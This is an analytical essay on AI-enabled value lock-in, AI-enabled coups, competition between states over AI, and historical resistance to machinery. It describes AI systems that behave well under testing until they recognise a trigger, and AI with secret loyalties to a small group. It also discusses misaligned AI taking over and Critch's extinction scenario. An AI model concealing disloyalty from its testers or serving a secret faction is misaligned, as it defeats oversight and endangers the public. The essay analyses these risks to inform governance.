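But all these figures assume that the copies fail independently. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that ruins every copy at once, the yearly risk of losing them all can't fall below 1 in 10,000, even with a million copies. At that level of risk, the institution would have a good chance of lasting a thousand years but practically no chance of lasting a million years.

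Finnveden and colleagues discuss the physical version of this problem. A meteor that hits a computer destroys all the data in it, so the copies have to be far apart. Distance does not protect against a flaw that every copy has inherited. If the founders described their goals badly, all eleven copies would preserve the mistake. An argument that could persuade one copy to abandon the goals would probably persuade any identical copy that heard it.

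### Carrying them out faithfully

Error correction lets a computer store data and run programs accurately, but an AI system in charge of an institution also has to learn about the world. Finnveden and colleagues accept that what it learns might change its goals even if every calculation is correct. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions. If an AGI's values are spread out in the same way, its designers may be unable to separate them from everything else it learns.

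They propose several procedures to guard against drift. The institution could keep the original system untouched and start a fresh copy for each hard question, giving it only the information it needed. It could regularly reset the systems that do routine work. Systems on long assignments would have supervisors with less information about the task, which would make the supervisors less likely to drift in the same way. Many systems with slightly different backgrounds could vote on a decision, which would remove random drift but not drift they all shared. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares the fresh copy to a Supreme Court that could conjure the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them about the US Constitution.

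All of this assumes that developers can align an AGI. Finnveden and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how, but they expected the problem to be easier for a dominant institution than for today's companies. The institution would need only human-level AI. Without serious competitors, it could use slow and expensive methods, such as having many AI systems study every part of another system's network. Its founders might also accept a system that mostly shared their values, since leaving matters to their descendants would be unreliable too.

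Testing could still miss a disloyal system that behaved well until it met something its testers could not produce but it would recognise, such as the answer to a mathematical problem too hard for them to solve. Finnveden and colleagues would address this with supervision and tools for reading a system's internal computations. They think an institution willing to pay for such transparency could probably achieve it. If alignment fails altogether, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, so ordinary politics would not return.

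As a last resort, the institution could keep its AI systems away from anything that might change their values. It could forbid some kinds of philosophy, or stop technological progress entirely.

### Preventing disruption

Many regimes have tried to last and failed. Finnveden and colleagues look at four common causes of these failures and ask whether each would still operate after AGI.

Foreign powers have ended many regimes. Nazi leaders said their Reich would last a thousand years, but it fell after twelve, when Germany lost a world war. Foreigners can also cause change without invading. Japan had almost given up guns during its isolation, but its government wanted them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. AGI alone would not remove this source of change. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a world government would remove it, and claim only that enough of the world could set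 one up if it wanted to.

Rulers also die, and their successors often have different ideas. AI systems don't age, and medicine might one day stop people from ageing. Researchers disagree about how much difference this would make. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing.

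Social and technological change can also undermine a regime's values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect such upheavals to end once people have invented every major technology. The upheavals might end earlier if one group had overwhelming power and unlimited loyal AI workers, since an invention that suited a weaker group's values would probably not be enough for that group to win.

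Revolts succeed when a ruler's essential supporters change sides, or when rebels can defeat those supporters. If loyal AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials, the ruler would have no essential human supporters who could change sides. This is the loss of leverage that Duvenaud fears, but here someone causes it deliberately. Any remaining rebels would face a far stronger state, which could have an AI system watch every person all the time.

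Finnveden and colleagues calculate that in 2022, about $10 an hour would rent chips with probably at least as much computing power as a human brain. At that rate, such surveillance of one person would cost about $88,000 a year, several times the world's average income. They rely on prices continuing to fall, and cite historical declines of between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After ten years, such declines would reduce the annual cost to between about $300 and $15,000. They also think much less surveillance would probably be enough, provided the institution could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for parts of space it did not control.

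They worry less about natural disasters, citing an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the risk that one causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation this century. An AI civilisation would be safer still, because it would not catch diseases and could do without sunlight for several years. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity. A software weakness shared by every copy of a system would make a majority vote useless.

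Such an institution would also control the future of AI. Finnveden and colleagues note that it might depend on AI systems that were less capable but had more stable goals, and would then have to ban more capable ones to survive.

### What they do not claim

Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible, but they don't predict that anyone will build one. They think it possible that almost nobody would choose to build an institution they couldn't later change, and that most people would come to similar values if they reflected for long enough. They call the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, but consider faithful execution somewhat less certain. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by accepting complete stagnation. Leaving aside encounters with aliens,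 they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

They also don't say that lock-in would always be bad. Locking in bad values could be a permanent catastrophe, but people might also want to protect basic human rights permanently, or prevent anyone else from ever locking in something worse.

On this account, lock-in might not take a great effort. An institution could make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to extend its expected life to a few centuries, so there might be no particular day on which lock-in happened. Leaders might begin for ordinary reasons. If AGI greatly sped up technological and political change, people could live through several upheavals in a year, and a leader who only wanted to survive to old age would need much more stable institutions than exist now.

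### How a small group could gain control

The argument that nothing could disrupt the institution assumes that it already dominates the world. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it, but a small group might also try to take power by force or deception. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this possibility in their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, which Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* summarises, and identified three dangers. AI systems might be loyal to an individual leader instead of an institution. They might have undetectable secret loyalties. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI with powerful abilities in strategy, cyber-warfare or weapons development.

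With AI systems like these, as with Duvenaud's robot army, plotters would not need thousands of people to cooperate. A secret loyalty would also make the plot hard to discover even after it had begun. MacAskill's proposed safeguards include requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, limiting even senior executives' access to them, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having more than one branch of government oversee it. He presents these as ideas that still need careful examination.

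A group that seized one country could then try to extend its control to the world with AI that improves its own software. MacAskill argues that if this improvement were fast and sustained, the country that controlled the resulting systems, or potentially a company that did, might develop into something like a world government. The people in charge would decide which AI systems to build, what goals to give them and who could use them. Legislatures, investors and customers would influence AI only as far as those people allowed.

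Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, distinguishes lock-ins led by people without much help from AI, by people using AI, and by AI itself. It finds no concrete example of the last two so far. Its best examples of the first are the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mussolini. None of these came close to lasting for centuries, so they were not permanent and are lock-ins only in a loose sense of the term.

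### Whether goals can stay fixed

The economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of this argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson objected that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it "rots", meaning that old programs gradually stop working properly.

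Finnveden and colleagues, who published their paper two months later, rely on more than immortality. A city can't consult perfect copies of its founders or reset its citizens, so software is a better comparison. But a program usually stops working properly because the machines and programs around it change, even if its own code stays the same. Restoring the original code would not undo those changes. An institution that kept its goals intact would have a similar problem, because it would still have to decide what those goals meant in circumstances its founders never imagined.

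Suppose a constitution gives every person one vote, and it later becomes possible to copy a human mind onto a computer. Someone who made a million copies of themselves might then claim a million votes. Officials could run a stored copy of the founders' minds and ask how the rule should apply, but the answer might depend on how they described the situation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies in different ways and letting them debate. This would show whether the answer depended on the briefing, though the copies might never agree.

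Sometimes the goals themselves may conflict. Finnveden and colleagues describe a regime that wants to keep power, obey its population, and avoid interfering with people's beliefs. If a new technology led the population to want a different regime, the rulers would have to give up at least one of these goals, and error correction would not help them choose which.

The institution could avoid such dilemmas by stopping progress, but then it would never leave Earth. It could still rule for one or two billion years, until the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. The difficulty of interpreting old goals in new circumstances is therefore less of an obstacle for a stagnant tyranny than for a civilisation that wants to keep growing and learning while its values stay fixed.

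### Whether rivals would prevent it

Hanson's other main objection in Overcoming Bias is that entrenchment would first require someone to take over the world. He found it easy to imagine many immortal beings competing with one another, and pointed out that biologists until recently thought bacteria were immortal. He thought MacAskill had only one scenario that could produce a takeover, a single AI system suddenly becoming far more capable than everyone else, which he doubted would happen. He added that even a successful ruler of Earth would probably face competition from aliens in about a billion years.

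Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history, is more sympathetic to the idea of lock-in. But in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he also considers competition between societies the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. He describes three ways this competition might end anyway. Whoever first automated scientific research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, the major powers might divide up the galaxy and commit to leaving one another alone, or settlements in space might prove much easier to defend than to attack.

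In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives a similar list. He finds it difficult to see how competitive pressure could stop without a world government, strong cooperation between countries, or a strong advantage for defenders.

Lock-in might not need a single ruler, though. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that one country could lock in its own constitution and then keep its share of global power. Two countries could also build a treaty into all their military and police AI, so that neither could break it. Each would need to be sure what goals the other's systems had, and MacAskill assumes that researchers will first learn to understand AI systems much better. This answers the claim that many rivals make lock-in impossible, but it replaces the need for a single ruler with the need to verify an AI system's goals, which is also demanding.

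### From possible to likely

Karnofsky called his earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and admitted that no detailed technical report supported it. He had relied partly on informal notes by Jess Riedel. Riedel later co-wrote Finnveden and colleagues' paper, which grew partly out of an unfinished report of his and fills much of that gap. The paper strengthens the case that lock-in could happen but, as Karnofsky also cautioned, a government able to lock in its society might decide not to.

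He still worries because a society that is open to change can decide to close itself at any time, and may then never reopen. If the chance of a permanent lock-in were 0.1% a year, the chance of one within a thousand years would be about 63%.

This reasoning fails if people can keep reducing the yearly chance of lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a world where lock-in had become permanently very unlikely would already have stabilised one of its features. They are probably right that some kind of stability is likely over a long enough period, but it might be very limited, such as a lasting ban on world government, and the argument is no reason to expect it this century.

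Some people who take the idea seriously have made rough judgements about timing. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover, but gives no calculation for the figure. Karnofsky says he is "far from confident" in his thinking on lock-in, and that most of his wider argument about the century would hold without it.

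### Commitments that people can undo

People can give something, such as civil rights, lasting protection without making it unchangeable. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausible that the best institutions would resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. A constitution with an amendment procedure already works roughly like this, because its protections are hard to remove without a large majority that lasts for some time.

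MacAskill wants some commitments to be explicitly temporary. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and every law expires naturally after 19 years. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives the modern example of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Because the original terms were temporary, countries other than the United States were more willing to join.

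MacAskill suggests that major new laws should lapse after perhaps 20 years unless legislators renew them. AI might make 20 years far too long, so a law could instead expire after a set amount of computation. He thinks expiry dates of this kind especially suit laws on questions that nobody yet knows enough to settle, including what rights AI systems should have. In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he likewise warned that locking in today's best guesses could entrench errors that people can't yet see.

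A few rules might be worth keeping permanently because they help people change the others. Formation Research proposes a permanent rule against banning criticism, so that people could always question an established regime. But somebody would have to enforce this rule against governments that wanted to break it. Hanson warned on Overcoming Bias that a central power strong enough to restrain competition between nations could cause the lock-in it was supposed to prevent. Putting an expiry date on that power's authority would reduce this danger only if people outside it could refuse to renew the authority and enforce their refusal.

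## The view that competition decides

Hanson and Karnofsky both doubted that anyone could keep a society from changing while it still had rivals. A stronger view is that competition determines which technologies and institutions survive, whatever people prefer. Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who later co-wrote the essay on structural risk, defended a form of this view in 2015.

### Dafoe's version of determinism

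Scholars mostly use the term "technological determinism" to dismiss theories that leave too little room for human choice. Dafoe thought the term could be more useful, and he separated the claims it covers. A person can believe that technology drives social change without believing that it develops by its own logic. For example, a historian might think that Americans freely chose cars over trams, and that cars then rearranged American cities in ways nobody had chosen.

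The opposing school, constructivism, explains technologies by the interests and choices of the people around them. Dafoe argued that both schools can be right, depending mainly on the scale of the study. A researcher who spends a year in one factory will see managers, engineers and unions argue over which machine to install, and any of them might win. But a comparison of industrial countries over a century will show that nearly all of them electrified their factories.

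Dafoe called his proposed mechanism "military-economic adaptationism". Societies may use or refuse a technology as they like for a time. But if it adds a lot to wealth or military power, those that refuse it fall behind those that adopt it. A rival may conquer them, take over their markets or frighten them into adopting the technology too. Technology then seems to follow its own course, although the pressure comes from other societies rather than the technology itself.

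How long a society can refuse a technology depends on how large an advantage the technology gives. As an illustration, suppose two countries start out equal and only one adopts a technology that makes its economy grow faster. If its economy gains 1% a year on the other, it will be twice as large after about 70 years. At 5% a year this takes about 14 years, and at 20% less than four. A government could refuse a technology with a 1% advantage for a generation without much trouble, which is why determinism can look wrong over short periods and right over long ones. If AI gave its users an advantage closer to 20%, determinism would look wrong for only a few years.

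### Japan and the gun

Tokugawa Japan is a popular test of this idea. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and the country's warring lords quickly adopted them. The Tokugawa family won control in 1600 and ruled a largely peaceful country, with little foreign contact, until 1868. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued in a 1979 book that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than two centuries. Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships in 1853, and Japan soon had to open its ports and rearm. The story fits Dafoe's mechanism well, since Japan could reject a powerful weapon only as long as no rival came to its shores.

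Historians of Japan reject much of this story, which Finnveden and colleagues also used. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises their findings. Villagers kept guns throughout the period, mostly to hunt and to protect crops from animals. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836. The "sword hunt" of 1588 ordered villagers to hand over all their weapons, but in practice it mainly restricted who could carry swords, so that people could tell warriors from everyone else.

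The use of guns against people did decline, as did large-scale production for war. Historians disagree about why. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post sympathetic to Perrin, quotes both sides. The historian Peter Lorge thinks the gunpowder revolution was "rendered irrelevant by peace", while Alexander Astroth argues that the government deliberately ended manufacture to keep guns from the regional lords. The post says that from 1607 the government required gunsmiths to get its approval for orders, and that for most of the eighteenth century it ordered only 35 large guns one year and 250 small ones the next.

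Some lords evaded the restrictions. *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, describes how the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking and then set up a hidden workshop, presumably because he thought he might still need guns. Either explanation of the decline is compatible with Dafoe's mechanism, since guns matter less when nobody is fighting, and a government that has beaten its rivals can limit their weapons.

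The events of 1853 are weaker evidence than they seem. Smith's *Five Myths About Early Modern Japan* calls the familiar story of an isolated country opened by Perry "a mythology". The claim that a ban on guns left Japan defenceless also fails, because Japan lacked steamships and modern industry, which a few hundred thousand more matchlocks would not have supplied. Still, foreign power did help to bring down the Tokugawa government, and its successors industrialised quickly, so the broad claim about military competition survives.

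Japan also offers a test of whether weapons shape governments. In Europe, guns and strong states developed together over centuries, so it is hard to tell which caused the other. Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, pointed out that guns arrived in Japan on a known date, 1543. If they produced strong government, it should have appeared well after that. He found that regional lords had already been building effective governments since a civil war ended in 1477. He argues that infantry can resist cavalry only if each soldier trusts his neighbours not to run, that this trust usually comes from drill, and that only a fairly rich and powerful government can assemble and drill thousands of men. Lorge (2012), in *Japan and the wars of unification*, agrees that political change allowed armies to use guns effectively, and adds that Japan's unifiers later took society in the opposite direction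 from the one guns seemed to favour.

This is good evidence that guns were not the main cause, but competition remains a plausible one. Morillo describes the lords as fighting for survival while the number of independent domains steadily fell. That gave them a strong reason to govern effectively even before they had guns.

### Technologies that states left unbuilt

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected cases where people delayed or abandoned technologies that others expected them to pursue. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he notes that states gave up most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. A Soviet committee cancelled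 an early version of the internet.

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because weapons that were never built get little attention. When people do hear of one, they tend to assume that it would never have worked. Some of his examples are doubtful, though. He includes a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which Enomoto's evidence contradicts, and he attributes the early decline of electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, when poor batteries explain it at least as well.

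In many of the other cases, restraint brought little competitive disadvantage. A country with a large nuclear arsenal gave up almost nothing by not building Teller's bomb. The abandoned nuclear programmes are more impressive examples of restraint, because nuclear weapons work and some of these states had dangerous neighbours. But South Korea, for example, stopped under American pressure while American forces were helping to defend it, and having an ally's protection against its rivals made restraint easier.

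According to Maas, English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. England was still the first country to industrialise, so refusing one useful technology need not ruin a society that adopts many others.

A determinist could answer that each rejected technology was too minor to count, or that the society that rejected it would eventually have lost. In *No True Scotland*, Maas objects to some such replies because a theory that excludes every counterexample can never be proved wrong. He accepts that competition can matter a great deal, but points out that societies with simpler technology sometimes won. The Sea Peoples, for instance, were among the enemies of the Bronze Age states that collapsed around 1200 BC. Elaborate supply chains also left some states more exposed to ecological shocks.

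AI looks like a harder case for restraint than most of those on Maas's list. States have found it easier to abandon a technology when it would be useful only at the end of a long and uncertain project, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI earns money at each stage of its development, and many companies and governments are developing it. Even so, governments have slowed it before. In the early 1990s, the US defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

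### How rivalry could change the rules on AI

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how competition could keep pushing institutions in one direction even if the people and companies involved changed. His essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off soon catches up. It may therefore be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Critch calls this kind of process "agent-agnostic" because it doesn't depend much on who carries out each step.

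He illustrates it with several versions of one story. In the first, companies adopt AI software that does their managers' jobs, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. In the second, software replaces engineers first and managers later. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract them, and those countries' economies boom. Stricter countries then have to loosen their own rules or lose importance. Every version ends with automated companies using up land, water and air that people need, until humanity dies out.

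Other researchers objected that an AI system loyal to a company's shareholders would not let them starve, and could warn the board of what was happening. Critch replied that boards would already have told their systems to stop consulting them, since meetings made a company slower than its competitors. He added that every board would want the others to slow down too, but the boards would fail to make a deal. This is a believable account of how directors might lose touch with their companies, but it is less convincing as an account of extinction, because people running out of food or oxygen would have an overwhelming reason to make that deal.

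Competition could weaken regulation even without such an extreme outcome. For example, one country might adopt AI widely and grow faster. Its rival might then relax its rules to catch up, which would let its developers release better systems sooner and put pressure back on the first country. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) treats harmful feedback loops as one of three main kinds of structural risk from AI, and argues that AI can change power and incentives across society.

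American policy in November 2026 shows some of this pressure. Early in the month, President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Making safety rules conditional on a rival's progress is what one would expect from Critch's account. But the statements do not prove that rivalry caused the policy. A politician who opposed regulation for other reasons, such as pressure from industry, might also cite competition with China.

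On the day of that second statement, a new regulation took effect. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia's chips in other countries without importing them. According to unnamed sources in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

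So competition can produce more regulation as well as less. A government that wants to stay ahead can speed up its own developers or slow down its rival's. The chip rule is meant to slow down China's developers, at some cost to American suppliers. Its long-term effect is uncertain because it also gives China a stronger reason to develop its own chips.

### Whether competition prevents permanence

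If Dafoe's mechanism is strong, a country that locked in its institutions would eventually lose to a rival that kept adapting, unless one side had already won outright or the serious rivals had agreed to stop competing. Japan's unification involved both conquest and agreement. Morillo writes that by the 1570s the major lords were too strong for any one of them to expect to conquer the rest, so the final settlement was partly a federation. It lasted more than 250 years but covered only Japan.

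Competition could also make gradual disempowerment harder to reverse. If countries have to keep adopting more capable AI to survive, competition could erode a dictator's plans or a bill of rights, and no particular law or constitution would be safe. But the pressure to adopt AI would remain, and people might keep losing influence under one government after another.

### Changing the terms of competition

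Rivals also make treaties, share rules and trade with one another, which all affect what competition rewards. A simple game shows how. Suppose two countries must each choose between developing AI carefully and developing it fast. The numbers are invented and show how good each result is for the country making the choice.

| This country's choice | If the other is careful | If the other is fast |
|---|---|---|
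| Careful | 3 | 1 |
| Fast | 4 | 2 |

Going fast is better by 1 whatever the other country does, so both go fast and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they could get by being careful. If a treaty imposes a penalty worth 2 on any country that goes fast, being careful becomes the better choice in every case, even though the countries are still rivals. But the penalty only works if inspectors are likely enough to catch a country that cheats. In this example, the chance of detection has to be above 50%. At 40%, the expected penalty is 0.8, which is less than the 1 a country gains by going fast.

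Dafoe's theory allows for such changes. He treats military and economic competition as a special case of a broader selection process, which can also include the social influences that constructivists study. Critch thinks some agent-agnostic processes are good. He endorses a proposal for private regulators to compete at finding better ways to control AI risks, and cites research on industries where competition raised standards.

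Tokugawa Japan had an informal rule of this kind. Lords and villagers both had guns, but Enomoto reports that they generally did not fire on each other during protests. Villagers used guns to signal to one another, and lords feared that shooting at villagers would cost them their legitimacy. The central government also punished lords who broke the rule. No such authority stands above the United States and China, so an agreement between them would have to rely on inspection and on each side's ability to punish the other.

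Trade provides some of that leverage. Chinese developers want American chips and American companies want Chinese customers, so each side has something to lose if a deal collapses. Chip licences could also help inspectors find out who is using large amounts of computing power. Proposals to pace AI development would be easier to reconcile with Trump's condition about China if China accepted the same limits. But Washington now uses its control over chips to hold China back, so Beijing has little reason to trust that control as a neutral way to enforce a treaty.

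## The view that societies push back

Treaties are one way to restrain AI, but workers, voters and users can also resist it. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual decline mostly neglect this resistance. He found that in the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh, feedback between the economy, the state and other parts of society only reinforces the danger. Both scenarios leave out balancing feedback, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

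It is a little unfair to say that Kulveit and his co-authors overlooked resistance. Jedlička himself reports that they considered revolt and expected it to fail because security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

Showing that people will resist a change does not show that they will succeed, because the outcome also depends on how strong their resistance is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reinforcing links return 0.9 of any change and public reaction removes 0.4. The loop gain falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the final effect is twice the original change instead of ten times. But if the links return 1.3 and the reaction removes only 0.2, the gain is 1.1 and the change still grows without limit.

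### How resistance could arise

Jedlička starts with how people interpret a technology, because they respond to what they believe about it as well as to what it does. The standard example is a run on a healthy bank, which fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, he suggests that whether AI caused a company's layoffs matters less than whether the public blames AI for them. Self-fulfilling beliefs can also advance AI development, as when investors who expect AGI pay for the computers that developers need to attempt it.

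Beliefs have larger effects when people organise around them. Marx predicted conflict between workers and capitalists, and his followers turned the prediction into a political programme, which gave their opponents something to organise against. Jedlička imagines a similar split between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and incomes depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. He sees early signs of the second group in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and American screenwriters' demands for protective rules in 2023. He accepts that these protests are too small to stop AI's spread, but thinks displaced professionals may organise better than earlier displaced workers did.

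Political systems will also respond differently. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and stronger social insurance, which might soften the effect of job losses. China's Communist Party can control how companies use AI and what people hear about it. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at several speeds rather than uniformly, as a "global and permanent" disempowerment would require. That depends largely on whether the stricter societies can keep their rules while competing with the others. He adds that early choices can constrain later ones, as they did with railway gauges.

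The psychological mechanisms Jedlička describes could lead people either to resist AI or to defend it. When people feel that their freedom is threatened, they often try to restore it, a response psychologists call reactance. Someone who feels watched or directed by AI might react this way. But people also become attached to machines. In a home study by Nozawa and colleagues that Jedlička describes, children formed strong bonds with robots within days, even though the robots could not speak, and turned to them for security when separated from their mothers. Children who grow up with AI companions might later defend them.

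Several of these mechanisms could therefore strengthen either side. They support Jedlička's claim that the future could unfold in more ways than the gradual scenarios allow, but they don't show that resistance will usually win.

### The social singularity

The "technological singularity" is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms society. Jedlička argues that the social upheaval could come before the technology, while most accounts assume it would come with the technology or after it. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social life that people cause because they expect advanced AI, whether or not it ever arrives.

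For example, voters who expected AGI within three years might elect a government that closed the largest data centres. The forecast would then have helped prevent what it predicted. Ordinary protests and regulatory delays don't qualify, because Jedlička reserves the term for responses strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. He also allows for less hopeful outcomes. People may ignore the warnings, or a government may crush a revolt and emerge stronger, which could delay change for decades.

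The idea is hard to test. Jedlička gives no measure of when a response becomes strong enough, and he says that people who anticipate the singularity may speed it up as well as slow it down. A government that poured money into AI for fear of a rival reaching AGI first would also be responding to an expectation. The timing is uncertain too, since upheavals often surprise even the participants. One reason, which Aidt and Franck take from the economist Timur Kuran, is that people hide their willingness to riot until they see others joining in.

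### The Luddites

"Luddite" now means someone who dislikes new technology, but the movement began in 1811 among Nottinghamshire knitters whose trade had used stocking frames for about two centuries. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they objected to low rates, untrained workers, payment in goods instead of cash, and the use of large frames to make inferior products. At first they removed wires from the frames and left the wires in churches as security for the employers' good behaviour. When that failed, they broke a reported 60 frames in one night. About two weeks later a public meeting agreed to restore the old rates, which calmed the knitters for a while. In November they attacked a hosier's house and destroyed the new wide frames but left the standard ones alone.

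In *The machine breakers*, Hobsbawm (1952) described workers' destruction of machines as "collective bargaining by riot". Workers who were scattered across many villages and had no strike fund could not easily stop production by walking out, but breaking the machines ensured that nobody else would run them.

In Yorkshire the Luddites did oppose the machines themselves. Shearing frames replaced croppers, skilled workers who finished woollen cloth by hand. Within a fortnight of the first attacks around Leeds, most frames outside the largest mills were out of use, because Luddites had smashed them or owners had disabled them. The large mills were harder to attack. Soldiers helped defend one at Rawfolds in April 1812, and two Luddites died there. Others later assassinated a mill owner, William Horsfall.

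Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years in a penal colony to death. The government deployed 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. After trials at York in January 1813, the authorities executed seventeen men, including the croppers' leader, George Mellor, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

The Luddites won some temporary wage agreements but did not stop the factories. Griffin attributes the end of organised machine-breaking in the cloth trades to repression and to the strength of the mechanised mills. Earlier resistance had sometimes delayed new machines for longer. Riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies out of widespread use there until the late 1780s, and attacks in Wiltshire in 1802 delayed cloth-finishing machines by several years.

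### The Swing Riots

Farm labourers had more success against the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of their winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began destroying the machines, and unrest spread across 45 counties. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) count more than 3,000 incidents, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Some rioters signed their threats "Swing", which gave the movement its name.

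Caprettini and Voth tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes where they found the machines and 13.6% elsewhere. But other differences between parishes might explain both the machines and the riots, and farmers who feared riots might have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, which grew badly in Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots from 1830 to 1832, although they had not been calmer before then. This is good evidence that the machines were one important cause, alongside a poor harvest and existing poverty.

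The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where displaced labourers could look for other jobs. Caprettini and Voth treat this result as suggestive. If the same pattern holds for AI, resistance would be strongest where displaced workers could not find other jobs.

A court gave the first machine-breakers only four days in jail, and other labourers took this as a sign that the men had been right. The government later sent troops and set up special courts. Griffin reports 1,976 cases in all, which led to 644 prison sentences, 19 executions and 505 transportations to a penal colony.

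Many farmers raised wages during the riots and soon cut them again. By 4 December 1830, road workers from one Sussex parish were already marching to complain of a broken agreement. The effect on machinery lasted longer, and in many districts threshing machines did not return to general use until the start of the 1840s. An earlier version of the economic study, Caprettini and Voth (2017), also found that patenting and technology adoption slowed for decades in the affected areas. The published article does not repeat this finding, so the delay of about ten years is the safer conclusion.

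The riots also influenced the 1831 election. By Aidt and Franck's lowest estimate, they explain about half of the increase in seats for pro-reform politicians. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) found that violent unrest in towns, but not in the countryside, had some influence on how members of Parliament voted on reform in March 1831. The labourers therefore apparently did more to change who sat in Parliament than to persuade sitting members. But the Great Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to more property owners and tenants with substantial holdings, not to farm labourers.

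One reason poor labourers could delay the threshing machine when skilled croppers could not delay theirs is that many of the labourers' employers partly agreed with them. Hobsbawm quotes an official in Wiltshire who reported that farmers had left machines out for the rioters to destroy. Some magistrates recommended giving up the machines, and Lord Melbourne had to remind them that the law protected machines like any other property. The radical journalist William Cobbett argued that threshing machines were not even profitable. Hobsbawm says it is impossible to know how much of the delay was due to the rioters and how much to reluctant employers.

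Dafoe argues that people can refuse a technology for longer when its advantage is small. Protesters may be able to keep AI out of a job where it saves a little money, but they would have more trouble keeping it out of an industry where every competitor uses it to halve costs.

### Slow adoption and AI as normal technology

Institutions might also adapt without riots if AI spreads slowly enough. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue against treating AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They use the phrase to describe AI today, predict its foreseeable future, and recommend how to treat it.

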